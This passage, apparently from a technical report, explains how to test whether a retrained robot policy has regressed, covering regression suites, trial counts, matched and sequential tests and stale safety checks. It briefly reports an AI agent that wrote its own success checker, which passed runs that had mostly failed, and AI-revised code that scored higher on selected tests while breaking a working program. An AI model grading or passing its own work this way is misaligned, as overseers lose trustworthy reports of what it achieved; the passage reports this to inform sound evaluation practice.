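The comparison should start with a log of everything that differs between A and B, including the starting weights, the data and how it was edited, which weights were free to change, the learning rate, the length of training, the seed, the cameras and the control software. Even the fixed constants that scale a policy's inputs and actions can matter. Karli and Fitzgerald got 72.4% success overall when they recalculated these constants for the mixed data and 61.6% when they kept the old ones.

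Next, the developer can give both versions the same stored observations and compare the actions they output. The observations should include moments when the robot is at rest, when it needs precision, and when a person is close. Because most of these policies pick actions partly at random, the developer should also compare A with itself to see how much disagreement is normal. Cowling proposes checking for policies that might never start by showing them the opening frames and seeing whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this predicts behaviour on the robot.

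Averaging the differences would repeat the mistake described above. Kim and colleagues developed a method that partly avoids it. For each moment in a successful recorded run, they measure how much the actions vary at similar moments in other successful runs. A policy that stays within this range scores 1, and a larger deviation scores less. They multiply the scores along the run, so an early mistake also lowers the score of every later moment. If five moments score 1, 1, 0.2, 1 and 1, the plain average is 0.84, but the running products are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.52. In the box-packing experiment, this score fell by 1.4% when the noise was spread out and by 52.7% when it was concentrated at critical moments.

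The method was designed to rank checkpoints, but it also worked in simulation with successful runs of another policy as the reference, so a developer could try it with version A's successful runs. It doesn't estimate a success rate or a failure probability, and it can't show what B would do in situations that only B's actions lead to. Under further assumptions, differences between A's and B's actions can bound the difference between their failure probabilities. Without those assumptions, the developer can use large differences on stored observations to decide where to test, but can't justify skipping tests because the differences are small.

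The developer then runs both versions on the robot, task by task, with the same scenes and preferably on the same day in alternating order. The new version tested must be the exact checkpoint that will be deployed, because a checkpoint trained with the same recipe but another seed may behave differently. It helps to record how far each run got. Cowling, for example, noted whether the arm started, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it. The developer also needs to count harmful events separately. Ten or twenty runs per task are enough to find a task on which performance has collapsed, but a formal comparison requires many more.

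Finally, the developer can rank kinds of change by how much they have disturbed behaviour in the past, and use the ranking to decide how much to retest. The published results give only a rough starting order, because they come from different robots, simulators and tasks:

| What changed | Effect on task success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new tasks only | Earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% | Garg and colleagues |
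| Fine-tuning 17% of π0.5's weights instead of adding LoRA weights equal to 0.07% | 65% instead of 4% | Cowling |
| Pointing the head camera straight down, with the same weights | Fell from 90.8% to 51.6% | Garg and colleagues |
| Cutting motionless openings from the demonstrations | Rose from 3% to 33% | Cowling |
| Fine-tuning on new tasks with old demonstrations mixed in | Earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 85.6% | Garg and colleagues |
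| Changing only the seed | Up to 4 points on average over many tasks, but from 10% to 70% among SmolVLA models on one task | *WorldToken*; Cowling |

A change in the upper rows calls for rerunning every task, even those the update was not meant to affect. The seed is at the bottom because its effect is usually small, but the SmolVLA models show that a developer can't count on that for a particular policy. A company that keeps the results of these comparisons from one release to the next can replace this order with one based on its own robots.

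## Building a regression test suite and using the failures of earlier versions

A more systematic check is needed to find losses smaller than the collapse of a whole skill. Software engineers use a regression test suite, a fixed set of test cases rerun on every version. For a robot policy, each case needs a starting scene, an instruction, a time limit and a rule for judging the run.

### Choosing the cases

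The obvious first cases are failures of earlier versions. If version A once dropped a box while turning into an aisle, the developer can rebuild that scene and see whether version B drops the box too. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a learned driving simulator that recreates recorded failures so that developers can test whether an update resolves them.

A failed run often begins normally, so the developer has to choose where in the run the test starts. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs in simulation, and annotators marked the point after which the robot never got back on track. The simulator replays the recorded actions up to that point, and then the policy under test takes over. On one of the two simulation platforms, four policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the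 same states.

A state taken from version A's failures is especially hard for A. Version B may pass it merely because B is different, and B may have its own unrecorded difficult states. Li and colleagues left out runs with irreversible damage, since no policy could recover from them. Those failures matter most in a safety suite, so the developer should start each such test case a few seconds before the damage, while a good policy could still avoid it.

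Tests built from past failures cover only problems that have already occurred. For other hazards, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military systems, recommends generating scenarios from models of possible faults and threats. It also describes failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component of a system could fail and what would happen as a result. For a kitchen robot, these methods might lead to test cases with a smeared lens, a slipping gripper or a child's hand on the counter.

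Some hazards involve switching between behaviours. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) tested driving policies that engineers had shrunk before deployment. With both methods of converting a policy to integer arithmetic, the converted policy could still keep its lane but failed when it had to interrupt its driving and then resume. A robot arm must do something similar when it pauses for a person's hand and then finishes the task.

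The suite should include ordinary tasks as well as hard ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that all four AI autopilots it tested had safety failures in situations that were not among the most critical. The failures occurred in one or two types of scenario per autopilot, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. A suite of only the hardest scenes would have missed them.

### Resetting the scene and judging the run

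If the starting scene differs between versions, the developer can't tell whether the policy or the scene caused a different result. In simulation, Li and colleagues accepted a replayed state only if the gripper and the objects were within 2 mm of their original positions and the camera images matched closely. Replay is much less reliable on hardware, because a small difference in the first contact can change the rest of the run. A person usually has to put the objects back, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a system called *AutoEval* that automates resets and success detection on real robots. With either kind of reset, the developer should record where the objects actually were at the start of each run.

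A developer can repeat simulated runs thousands of times, but the simulator may not reproduce the original failure. The developer should first check that version A still fails in simulation, because otherwise a pass by version B is little evidence that the failure is fixed. This check should be repeated whenever the simulator changes. *X-World 1.6* describes a simulator update that reproduced some recorded failures more faithfully and others less faithfully. Cases that depend on contact or timing also need physical runs.

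A run should pass a safety case only if no harm occurs and the robot makes some progress, such as reaching the object. The robot need not finish the task, but without the progress requirement, a robot that never moves would pass every case.

Automatic scoring needs to be checked too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored recorded runs with more carefully verified checkers, and verdicts changed on all three simulation benchmarks and for nearly every policy, though mostly in a few tasks. In a worse case from *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an AI agent wrote its own success checker, and 91% of the 699 later runs the checker marked as successful had failed.

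### How many times to run each case

Because most policies choose actions partly at random, passing a test case once is weak evidence that a version handles it reliably. Suppose version B fails a particular case 10% of the time. It will still pass ten independent runs in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs 29 runs, because 0.9^n first falls below 5% at n = 29.

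| Chance of failing the case | Chance of passing ten runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Running each of 200 cases 29 times takes 5,800 runs, or about 480 robot-hours at five minutes per run. A developer can save time by spreading the runs over variations of one hazard. If B fails 10% of the time when a hand enters the workspace, six runs of each of five such cases have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. But if B fails at that rate only when the hand comes from the left, and only one of the five cases tests this, its six runs have a 53% chance of producing no failures.

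In simulation, the repeats must use different random seeds, or the same run may simply happen again.

Rejecting a new version after any failed run makes sense for harmful events, but not for task success. A version that finishes an ordinary task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of failing at least once in 29 runs, even if it is no worse than its predecessor. Rules with small margins may also reject versions because of chance. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI models revised robot programs, and an automatic rule undid revisions that scored clearly worse than the best program so far. It undid 37% of revisions on a task where the margin was two objects out of eight, compared with 5% to 15% on tasks with a single object. Some of the undone revisions may have been harmless.

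### Lost cases

A lost case is one that the old version passed and the new version fails. *AgentDevel* (2026), which applies release engineering to software agents, bases its release decisions on lost and fixed cases because a total score shows only the difference between them:

passes of B = passes of A + fixed cases − lost cases.

Suppose version A passes 180 of 200 test cases, and version B passes 14 of the cases A failed but fails 8 that A passed. B then passes 186 cases, and the pass rate rises from 90% to 93%. The 8 new failures could still include every case in which a person reaches into the workspace.

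In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the starting conditions that simulated agents had encountered during training, this time with the fully trained agent. For a humanoid that had to stay upright, the failure rate over 10,658 starting conditions dropped only from 7.0% to 6.6%. The final agent stayed upright in 439 conditions where an earlier agent had fallen, but fell in 406 where an earlier agent had stayed upright. A test suite containing only old failures would have missed those 406, which were more than half of the final agent's roughly 700 failures.

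Some of these changes may be due to chance, because agents usually act more randomly during training. A developer who finds an apparent loss should run the case many more times on both versions before concluding that the loss is real.

Large losses can also disappear in an average. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, assembled simulated controllers from separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and trained each module from four seeds. On a task where two arms fit a peg into a hole, replacing the reaching module changed the success rate by between −59 and +55 percentage points. The average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, largely because the experiment made each swap in both directions.

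Qin and colleagues also tried to reduce retesting. They first tested the new module alone, and ran the whole controller only if the old and new modules scored within ten points of each other. Over 48 possible updates, this method gave the right answer 81% of the time with half the effort of always testing the whole controller. It can't be used on a policy whose single network controls the entire task.

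A model can lose cases it previously passed when only the test software changes. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, kept a video model's weights fixed and changed only the code that ran and scored it on 506 tests. Fixing a bug changed 11 results but moved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A second change altered 214 results and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%, although correct answers fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more tests ended without a clear verdict, and the calculation excluded them.

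It helps to report lost cases as a share of the cases the old version passed. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) shows why, although it compared runs with and without a sudden change in the scene, not two versions of a policy. SmolVLA's success rate fell by 11.0 percentage points, the smallest drop among fourteen policies. But SmolVLA had succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without the change, and the change broke 56.1% of those successes, the largest share of any policy.

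Requiring a higher score before release can help keep out worse versions. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model went through several rounds of training on its own failures. When the developers accepted every new version, the fourth round lowered the score on a separate test set from 0.751 to 0.701. But a version can score higher and still fail cases that an earlier version passed. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes robot code that scored better on selected tests after an AI system revised it, but broke a program that had worked before. A stopping check in the revised code kept the robot from finishing a task with a coffee mug, and the program succeeded when the researchers bypassed the check. For a policy that works near people, a reasonable release rule is to require a higher score and also block any version confirmed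 to fail a safety test that an earlier version passed.

### Why a passed suite does not bound the failure probability

Suppose version B passes all 200 cases 30 times each. These 6,000 runs do not justify using the 3/n formula to claim a failure probability below 1 in 2,000, because a developer chose the cases rather than drawing them at random from the operational profile.

The suite may omit situations that matter. Suppose it covers the kinds of scene that make up 95% of real tasks, and B never fails in those. If B fails once in every 200 of the remaining tasks, its overall failure probability is 0.05 × 0.005, or 2.5 in 10,000. That is too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, but repeating the suite would not reveal the problem.

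If the developer fine-tunes the policy on recorded failures and then tests it on them, a pass may only mean that the policy learned those scenes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) retested simulated humanoids on the starting positions from which they had fallen during training. One of the five fully trained humanoids did not fall from any of these positions but still fell from others.

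Such training can also cause forgetting. The driving model in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* improved its score on the targeted skill from 0.390 to 0.796, but its loss on the original tasks rose by 41.3%. Mixing in old data for half of the training limited the rise to 4.3%. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), one driving model retrained on difficult states still completed its training track every time, but its success rate on another track fell from 70% to 57%.

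The developer should keep some recorded failures, and near-copies of the same scenes, out of the training data. Li and colleagues do this with a fixed split of 800 training and 200 test cases on each platform. Even held-out cases become less informative if the developer uses them to choose among many versions.

A failed case can be much more conclusive than a passed suite. If B causes harm in 10% of runs of a scene that makes up one task in 500, that scene alone adds 2 in 10,000 to the failure probability. No number of passes on other cases can then support a claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

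### Keeping track of stale checks

A passed check applies only to the system the developer tested, and in most robots more than the policy weights will change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording which checks ran against which component versions, and marking a check as stale when something it depends on changes. The survey inferred this requirement from problems in published systems, and nobody has yet tested it over several generations of a robot that revises itself.

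One of its examples concerns the constants that scale a policy's actions. Suppose a safety guard limits the policy's speed command to 0.5, on a scale where 1 means one metre per second. After retraining, the developer recalculates the scale so that 1 means 1.6 metres per second. The guard still limits the command to 0.5, but the arm can now move at 0.8 metres per second. A record that linked the speed check to the scale would have marked the check as stale.

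The table shows how such a record might work for an arm whose emergency stop and force limiter operate independently of the policy:

| Earlier check | After fine-tuning | After fitting a new gripper | After moving the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pauses when a hand approaches | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| The arm stops quickly enough in an emergency | Valid if the speed limit still holds | Stale, because the weight may differ | Valid |
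| The force limiter prevents a crushing grip | Valid | Stale | Valid |
| The camera software detects dropped loads | Stale, because the new version may drop them differently | Stale | Stale |

Fine-tuning makes every earlier check of the policy's own behaviour out of date, so the record saves work mainly on checking hardware and separate safeguards. Testing each new part separately isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues say that a release needs evidence about the complete combination of components.

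The record also has to include conditions outside the robot. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from software. AI models wrote and improved programs that decide who has permission to do what. The programs passed thorough tests, but when the researchers added a new condition on which permissions depended, 22 of 24 program versions from one model were unsafe. A warehouse robot could have the same problem if the operator removed a fence that its safety tests relied on.

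Huo and colleagues automate part of this bookkeeping with test software that stores identifiers for the model, the data and the scoring code with every result, and will not combine results from different versions. They suggest running a small set of tests after every change and the whole suite for scheduled releases. For a robot, developers can use the small set to reject a bad version early, but a release that affects safety still needs the full suite.

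### Predicting failures from weaker versions

Rerunning old failures finds only the ones that remain. Uesato and colleagues used old failures to predict where an improved agent would fail next.

In one study, agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to drive a simulated car or keep a humanoid standing. Of the five trained humanoids, the one with the median failure rate fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, or runs. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the humanoid needed for training. But the agents had failed much more often earlier in training, and the logs contained those failures.

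A neural network learned from these logs to estimate the chance of failure given the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. This typically took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for driving and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. The median reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold, respectively. Even including the time to train the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing.

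The method works if weak and strong versions find the same situations difficult. Suppose that the chance of failure is

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of situation x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. All versions then rank the situations in the same order, and a weak version reveals that order sooner because it fails more often. The predictor can badly misjudge h(θ) and still send the tester to the right places. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down if the new version fails in entirely different ways. Fine-tuning could cause exactly that, for example if a policy forgets a task that every earlier version did well.

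The predictor can also help estimate the failure probability, which a regression suite can't do. The tester deliberately runs more of the dangerous situations and then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is how common the situation is in real use divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose 10% of a robot's trips go through crowded aisles, but the tester runs 10,000 trips through crowded aisles and 10,000 through empty ones. Each run in a crowded aisle has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each run in an empty aisle has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the robot fails ten times in crowded aisles and never in empty ones, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.2 / 20,000, or 1 in 10,000.

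With this method, Uesato and colleagues could usually estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three after 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and after 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The estimate can be too low if the predictor wrongly rates a situation as safe, because the tester then rarely tries it. In the example, one failure in an empty aisle would nearly double the estimate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

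Robot policies present two further obstacles. Calculating the weights requires knowing how common each situation is in real use, which is difficult for a robot that works in many homes. And a policy that learns from demonstrations doesn't act during training, so it leaves no log of failures. The developer would have to create one by running the policy's weaker checkpoints in simulation.

### Carrying a failure search from version to version

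Some failures depend on a sequence of events as well as the starting scene. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) trained an adversary, a separate agent, to cause such failures. In their driving simulation, the adversary controlled a pedestrian and received a reward for causing a collision and a small penalty for unlikely movements.

A series of experiments tested whether an adversary trained against one version could help find failures in the next. In one, a car had a blind spot that shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. Another used a grid-world agent saved at ten stages of its training. Two more used systems that were about equally capable but behaved differently.

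The simplest approach was to keep the previous adversary's network and retrain only its last layer. This gave the adversary a head start, but in three of the four experiments it ended up worse than one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest that what the network learned about one version was not useful enough for the next. They didn't test retraining the whole network, which might have worked better.

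A second approach combined all the earlier adversaries with a new one:

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q_new(s) + w₁(s)Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)Q_k(s).

Each Q estimates how useful every possible movement would be in situation s. The weights add up to 1 and are learned for each situation, so the combined adversary can use old experience where it helps and rely on the new adversary elsewhere. This improved the final results and reduced the training needed, by up to half for some versions in the grid world and more than tenfold for some versions of the car. When the systems behaved very differently, the combination could need more training than starting from scratch, until Corso and Kochenderfer added a way to adapt the old adversaries to the new system.

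The new adversary can learn about failures that none of the old adversaries caused. But the experiments measured how well it caused failures, not how many different kinds it found, so a search that quickly rediscovered a familiar kind of collision would have scored well.

### Searching for new kinds of failure

Biagiola and Tonella (2023) improved on Uesato's search in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. They also trained a predictor on failures from the agent's training, but then altered test scenes step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. This found 50% more failures than choosing among random scenes, and the failures were more varied.

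Xu and colleagues note that a search starting from recorded failures may just find the same ones again. They therefore counted a failure only if its starting condition was not already recorded as failing, and gave each method 50 tests. For a simulated car that had to stay on the road, their best searches from old failures found about five new ones, while using the same predictor to rank new random roads found about twelve. For a parking task, starting from old failures did better, finding about fifteen new failures compared with seven. A developer can't know in advance which approach will suit a new version, so it makes sense to use both.

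*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to four vision-language-action models that pick up objects in simulation. The search begins with varied scenes, learns which ones lead to failure, and then favours scenes that look risky but differ from those already tried. For one model, GR00T-N1.6, the success rate was 34.7% in these scenes, compared with 64.4% in the baseline tests. The failures were unsuccessful pickups, not harmful events. The search started with no data for each model, so the experiment doesn't show whether results from version A would speed up the search for version B's failures.

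A developer who uses any of these searches should also set aside some trials for tasks drawn at random from the operational profile. Random trials find rare failures slowly, but they don't depend on B failing where A did, and they count towards the 3/n bound.

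## Testing directly whether the new version is worse

A developer can test whether version B fails more often than version A by running both on tasks drawn from the operational profile and comparing the results. Random trials of version B alone show only how often it fails.

### Better, different or not worse

A comparison can support the claim that the new version is better than the old one, that the two differ, or that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. Researchers usually want to show that a new policy is better, but a company that retrained its policy to add a task mainly needs evidence that the robot hasn't got worse at its existing tasks.

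Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the new version is no worse, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a drawer-opening policy in simulation, using rewards from a model that scores camera images, and then ran it on a real arm. In 40 trials each, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 9 times and the fine-tuned one 15 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time, so the difference isn't significant, but the results are consistent with anything from a 5-point fall in the wrong-drawer rate to a 33-point rise. In a larger experiment with a different starting policy and 120 trials per condition, fine-tuning raised the rate from 8.3% to 24.2%, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

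A not-worse test, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, starts by assuming that B is worse by the full margin, and B passes only if the data rule that out. Too few trials therefore tend to block a release instead of allowing it.

The margin can't be zero. With a zero margin, B would pass only if the trials showed it was better than A. If the two were equally good, B would pass only about 5% of the time, no matter how many trials the developer ran. So a practical test supports the claim that B is at most a little worse than A, which is slightly weaker than the claim that B is no worse.

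### How many trials a not-worse test needs

Let s_A and s_B be the two versions' true success rates and δ the margin. The standard formula for the number of trials of each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)] / δ².

Setting z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. The squared sum is then 6.18. If both versions succeed 90% of the time and the margin is 5 percentage points,

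n = 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 445.

Both versions together need 890 runs, or about 74 robot-hours at five minutes each. The number grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

| Event | Rate if B equals A | Rate to rule out | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | 10% | 15% | 445 |
| Unfinished task | 10% | 12% | 2,800 |
| Unfinished task | 10% | 11% | 11,100 |
| Harmful failure | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 12,400 |
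| Harmful failure | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 124,000 |

The 5-point margin is less strict than it sounds, since it lets unfinished tasks rise by half. It would be far too loose for harmful failures, because a robot that hurt someone in 4% of its tasks would be within 5 points of one that never did.

Here too, an average across tasks can hide a loss on one of them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from Toyota Research Institute, found that fine-tuned models did better overall than policies trained from scratch. But on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, far less often than before fine-tuning. The robot never moved in 89 of the 200 runs. Testing 16 tasks separately with a 5-point margin would take about 7,100 trials of each version.

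The figure of 124,000 in the last row is too low. That many trials would produce only about a dozen failures per version, too few for the formula to be accurate. An exact test, based on how the failures divide between the two versions, needs somewhat more than 50 failures in total, which means over 250,000 trials of each version.

When failures are this rare, testing B alone against a fixed limit takes fewer trials than comparing it with A. Suppose the developer wants to show that B fails in fewer than 2 tasks in 10,000. If B's true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 97,000 trials of B are enough, with up to 12 failures allowed. A comparison would take more trials of B than that, plus the same number of trials of A, because the developer has to estimate two small rates instead of one.

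### Matched trials

A developer can often save trials by running the old version, A, and the new version, B, from the same starting conditions. Only discordant pairs, where one version succeeds and the other fails, provide evidence about which is better. These are either lost cases, where only A succeeds, or fixed cases, where only B does. The estimated change in success rate is (fixed − lost)/n, where n is the total number of pairs.

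If the versions were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often m tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs:

p = 2 × Σ C(m, j) / 2^m, summed from j = 0 to the smaller of the two counts,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs out of m. Luo and colleagues used it in their larger experiment, which ran in 120 rounds. Each round included one policy trained on the learned reward and one trained on actual task completion. In 26 rounds only the first opened the wrong drawer, and in 9 only the second did. A split that uneven has a probability of 0.006.

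The same counts can support a not-worse test, sometimes with a very different conclusion. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) compares two variants of a robot controller on 500 matched starts. One variant alone succeeded on 24 starts and the other alone on 17, a difference of 1.4 percentage points with p = 0.35. The uncertainty in that difference is about

√(24 + 17) / 500 ≈ 1.3 points.

Suppose the variant with 24 were the new version. Its one-sided 95% lower limit is 1.4 − 1.645 × 1.3, or about −0.7 points, so it would pass with a 1-point margin even though the data don't show that it is better. If the other variant were the new version, the limit would be −3.5 points, so it would pass with a 5-point margin but fail with a 2-point margin.

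When the versions are equally good, the test needs about 6.18 × q/δ² pairs, where q is the share of pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. Two unrelated policies that each succeed 90% of the time would disagree on 18% of starts, which again gives 445 pairs. If they tend to fail on the same starts and disagree on only 8%, 198 pairs are enough.

Robot policies may not agree that well. When Cowling retested unchanged checkpoints from the same placements, a third of the outcomes changed. At that level of disagreement, testing for a 5-point margin takes about 820 pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from the policy's random choice of actions. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) reduces it by giving both of its methods the same random noise as well as the same starts, though two sets of weights may turn the same noise into different actions.

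On hardware, the starts are never quite identical. In the Toyota study, operators placed objects by matching the live camera view to a stored image. They ran every policy once from each start before moving on to the next start, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design and points out that it spreads changes in lighting, wear and operator attention about equally across the policies. With this design, small placement errors mostly add discordant pairs, which makes the test less sensitive but doesn't bias it. A fixed order could bias it, for instance if B always handled a box that A had just dented.

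### Stopping early

A developer watching results come in will want to stop once the answer looks clear, but doing this with an ordinary test inflates the error rate. Suppose the versions are equally good and the developer tests for a difference at the 5% level after every 20 trials, up to 100. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, almost three times the intended rate. It would be 23% if the five tests used entirely separate data, but each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

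Sequential tests allow for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for results recorded as success or failure. The developer chooses a limit on the chance of a false alarm, say 5%, and a maximum number of trials per version, say 50. STEP divides the limit evenly over the trials, so each adds 0.1%, and the chance of a false alarm by the 20th trial must be at most 2%.

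A computer then works out the stopping rule before the robot moves. For every possible score after each trial, such as 9 successes for A and 17 for B after 20 trials each, it calculates the chance of reaching that score if the versions were equally good. It repeats this for about 100 values of their shared success rate. It then marks as many stopping scores as it can while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within the allowance for each of those values. During the test, the developer only has to look up the current score. If the trials run out before a stopping score appears, the test ends without a conclusion.

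Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding policy. The checkpoints succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Raising the maximum to 500 would have delayed the decision only to trial 23, so a generous maximum adds few trials when the gap is large. Small gaps take many more trials to detect. STEP reached no decision on two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and the researchers estimated that a reliable answer would take about 500 trials of each.

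STEP can show that B is better or that A is better. If it shows neither, the developer still can't conclude that B is not worse, for the same reason as with an ordinary test. Adapting STEP to test whether B is not worse would require a new stopping rule built around the margin.

Recording only success or failure also wastes information, since a robot that almost finishes scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. It keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the developer multiplies X by

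1 + ξ(r_B − r_A),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen before the pair runs. The test stops in B's favour when X reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error limit. If B always completes 80% of the subtasks and A 40%, and ξ is 0.5, each pair multiplies X by 1.2 and the test stops after 17 pairs.

If B is no better than A, X doesn't grow on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one coin into twenty, and X likewise has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks. The developer doesn't need to fix a maximum number of trials.

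The two teams' methods can be compared on recorded trials from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, covering five simulated tasks and five on real robots. The figures are total runs of both policies, and tasks that stayed undecided count in full:

| Method and type of score | Simulation (2,000 runs available) | Robot (500 runs available) |
|---|---|---|
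| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| An older general test, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Most of the saving comes from the richer scores, since the older test does about as well as N-SCORE when it uses them too. For safety, a developer could score each run by peak contact force or by distance from a person. But the average peak force could fall even as rare hard collisions became more common.

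N-SCORE also tests for improvement, but the developer can easily adapt it by adding the margin δ to each difference. X then can't grow on average when B is worse by δ or more, so reaching 20 is evidence that B is worse by less than δ, if at all. The adapted test needs far fewer pairs than the fixed test only when B is clearly better. If both versions succeed 90% of the time and the margin is 5 points, it would take about 440 pairs on average even with the best constant ξ, almost the same as the fixed test.

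A developer choosing among several checkpoints has to make many pairwise comparisons at once. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to this case by transferring the error allowance of settled comparisons to those still open. This needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than dividing the allowance evenly. Like the 3/n bound, all these methods assume independent trials.

### Using stored trials of the old version

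Running A again is expensive when the developer already has its earlier results. With n_A stored trials, the number of new trials of B must satisfy

0.09/n_A + 0.09/n_B = δ²/6.18

in the 90% example. With 1,000 stored trials and a 5-point margin, B needs about 290 new ones. With a very large store it needs about 220, so the developer runs a quarter of the 890 trials that a fresh comparison would take.

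The calculation assumes that A would still perform as it did when it was tested. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before a reorganisation of the lab, but failed in all 8 runs afterwards from the same starting conditions. Anyone who then compared a new policy with the stored 65% success rate would have blamed the policy for the effect of changes in the room. A change that improves performance, such as better lighting, is more dangerous because it could hide a real loss. Extra trials reduce chance variation but don't remove this bias.

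Smaller changes can matter too. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran several sessions testing policies that thread a nut onto a peg. Two policies scored 29 and 31 out of 50 in separate sessions, but 20 and 31 in the same session. Each session used new placements, and chance could explain much of the change, but a comparison across sessions would have shown a gap of 2 successes instead of 11. Ankile and colleagues therefore calculate significance only between policies run in the same session. *CLIFT* (2026) reuses the same object layouts in every fine-tuning cycle, which removes differences in placement but not in lighting or wear.

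Scoring can also drift. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three members of their team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. The Toyota study used written rubrics, but second reviewers still disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels, a rate nearly half the size of a 5-point margin. Developers who keep video of the old trials can have one person score both versions without knowing which is which.

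Stored trials of A are therefore a reasonable comparison for B if the robot, site, objects, starting placements and scoring rules are the same, and if A still performs as before when the developer reruns some of its trials alongside B's. A few reruns reveal only a large change. If A's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, the developer needs about 70 reruns for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even with a very large store of old trials. When something relevant has changed, or nobody recorded the old conditions, the developer should rerun A in full.

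Rerunning A doesn't help if the change was the reason for retraining. Suppose B was trained for a new camera that A has never used. A may do badly with that camera, so B could easily match A and still be worse than A was with the old camera. B has to meet a fixed standard instead.

### From common failures to rare ones

A few hundred trials of each version can show that B's success rate hasn't fallen by more than about 5 percentage points, and can reveal a large rise in any harmful event that was already common. But if the 445 trials of B include no harmful failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.67% on the probability of one, which is 67 times the 1 in 10,000 that the developer may want to claim.

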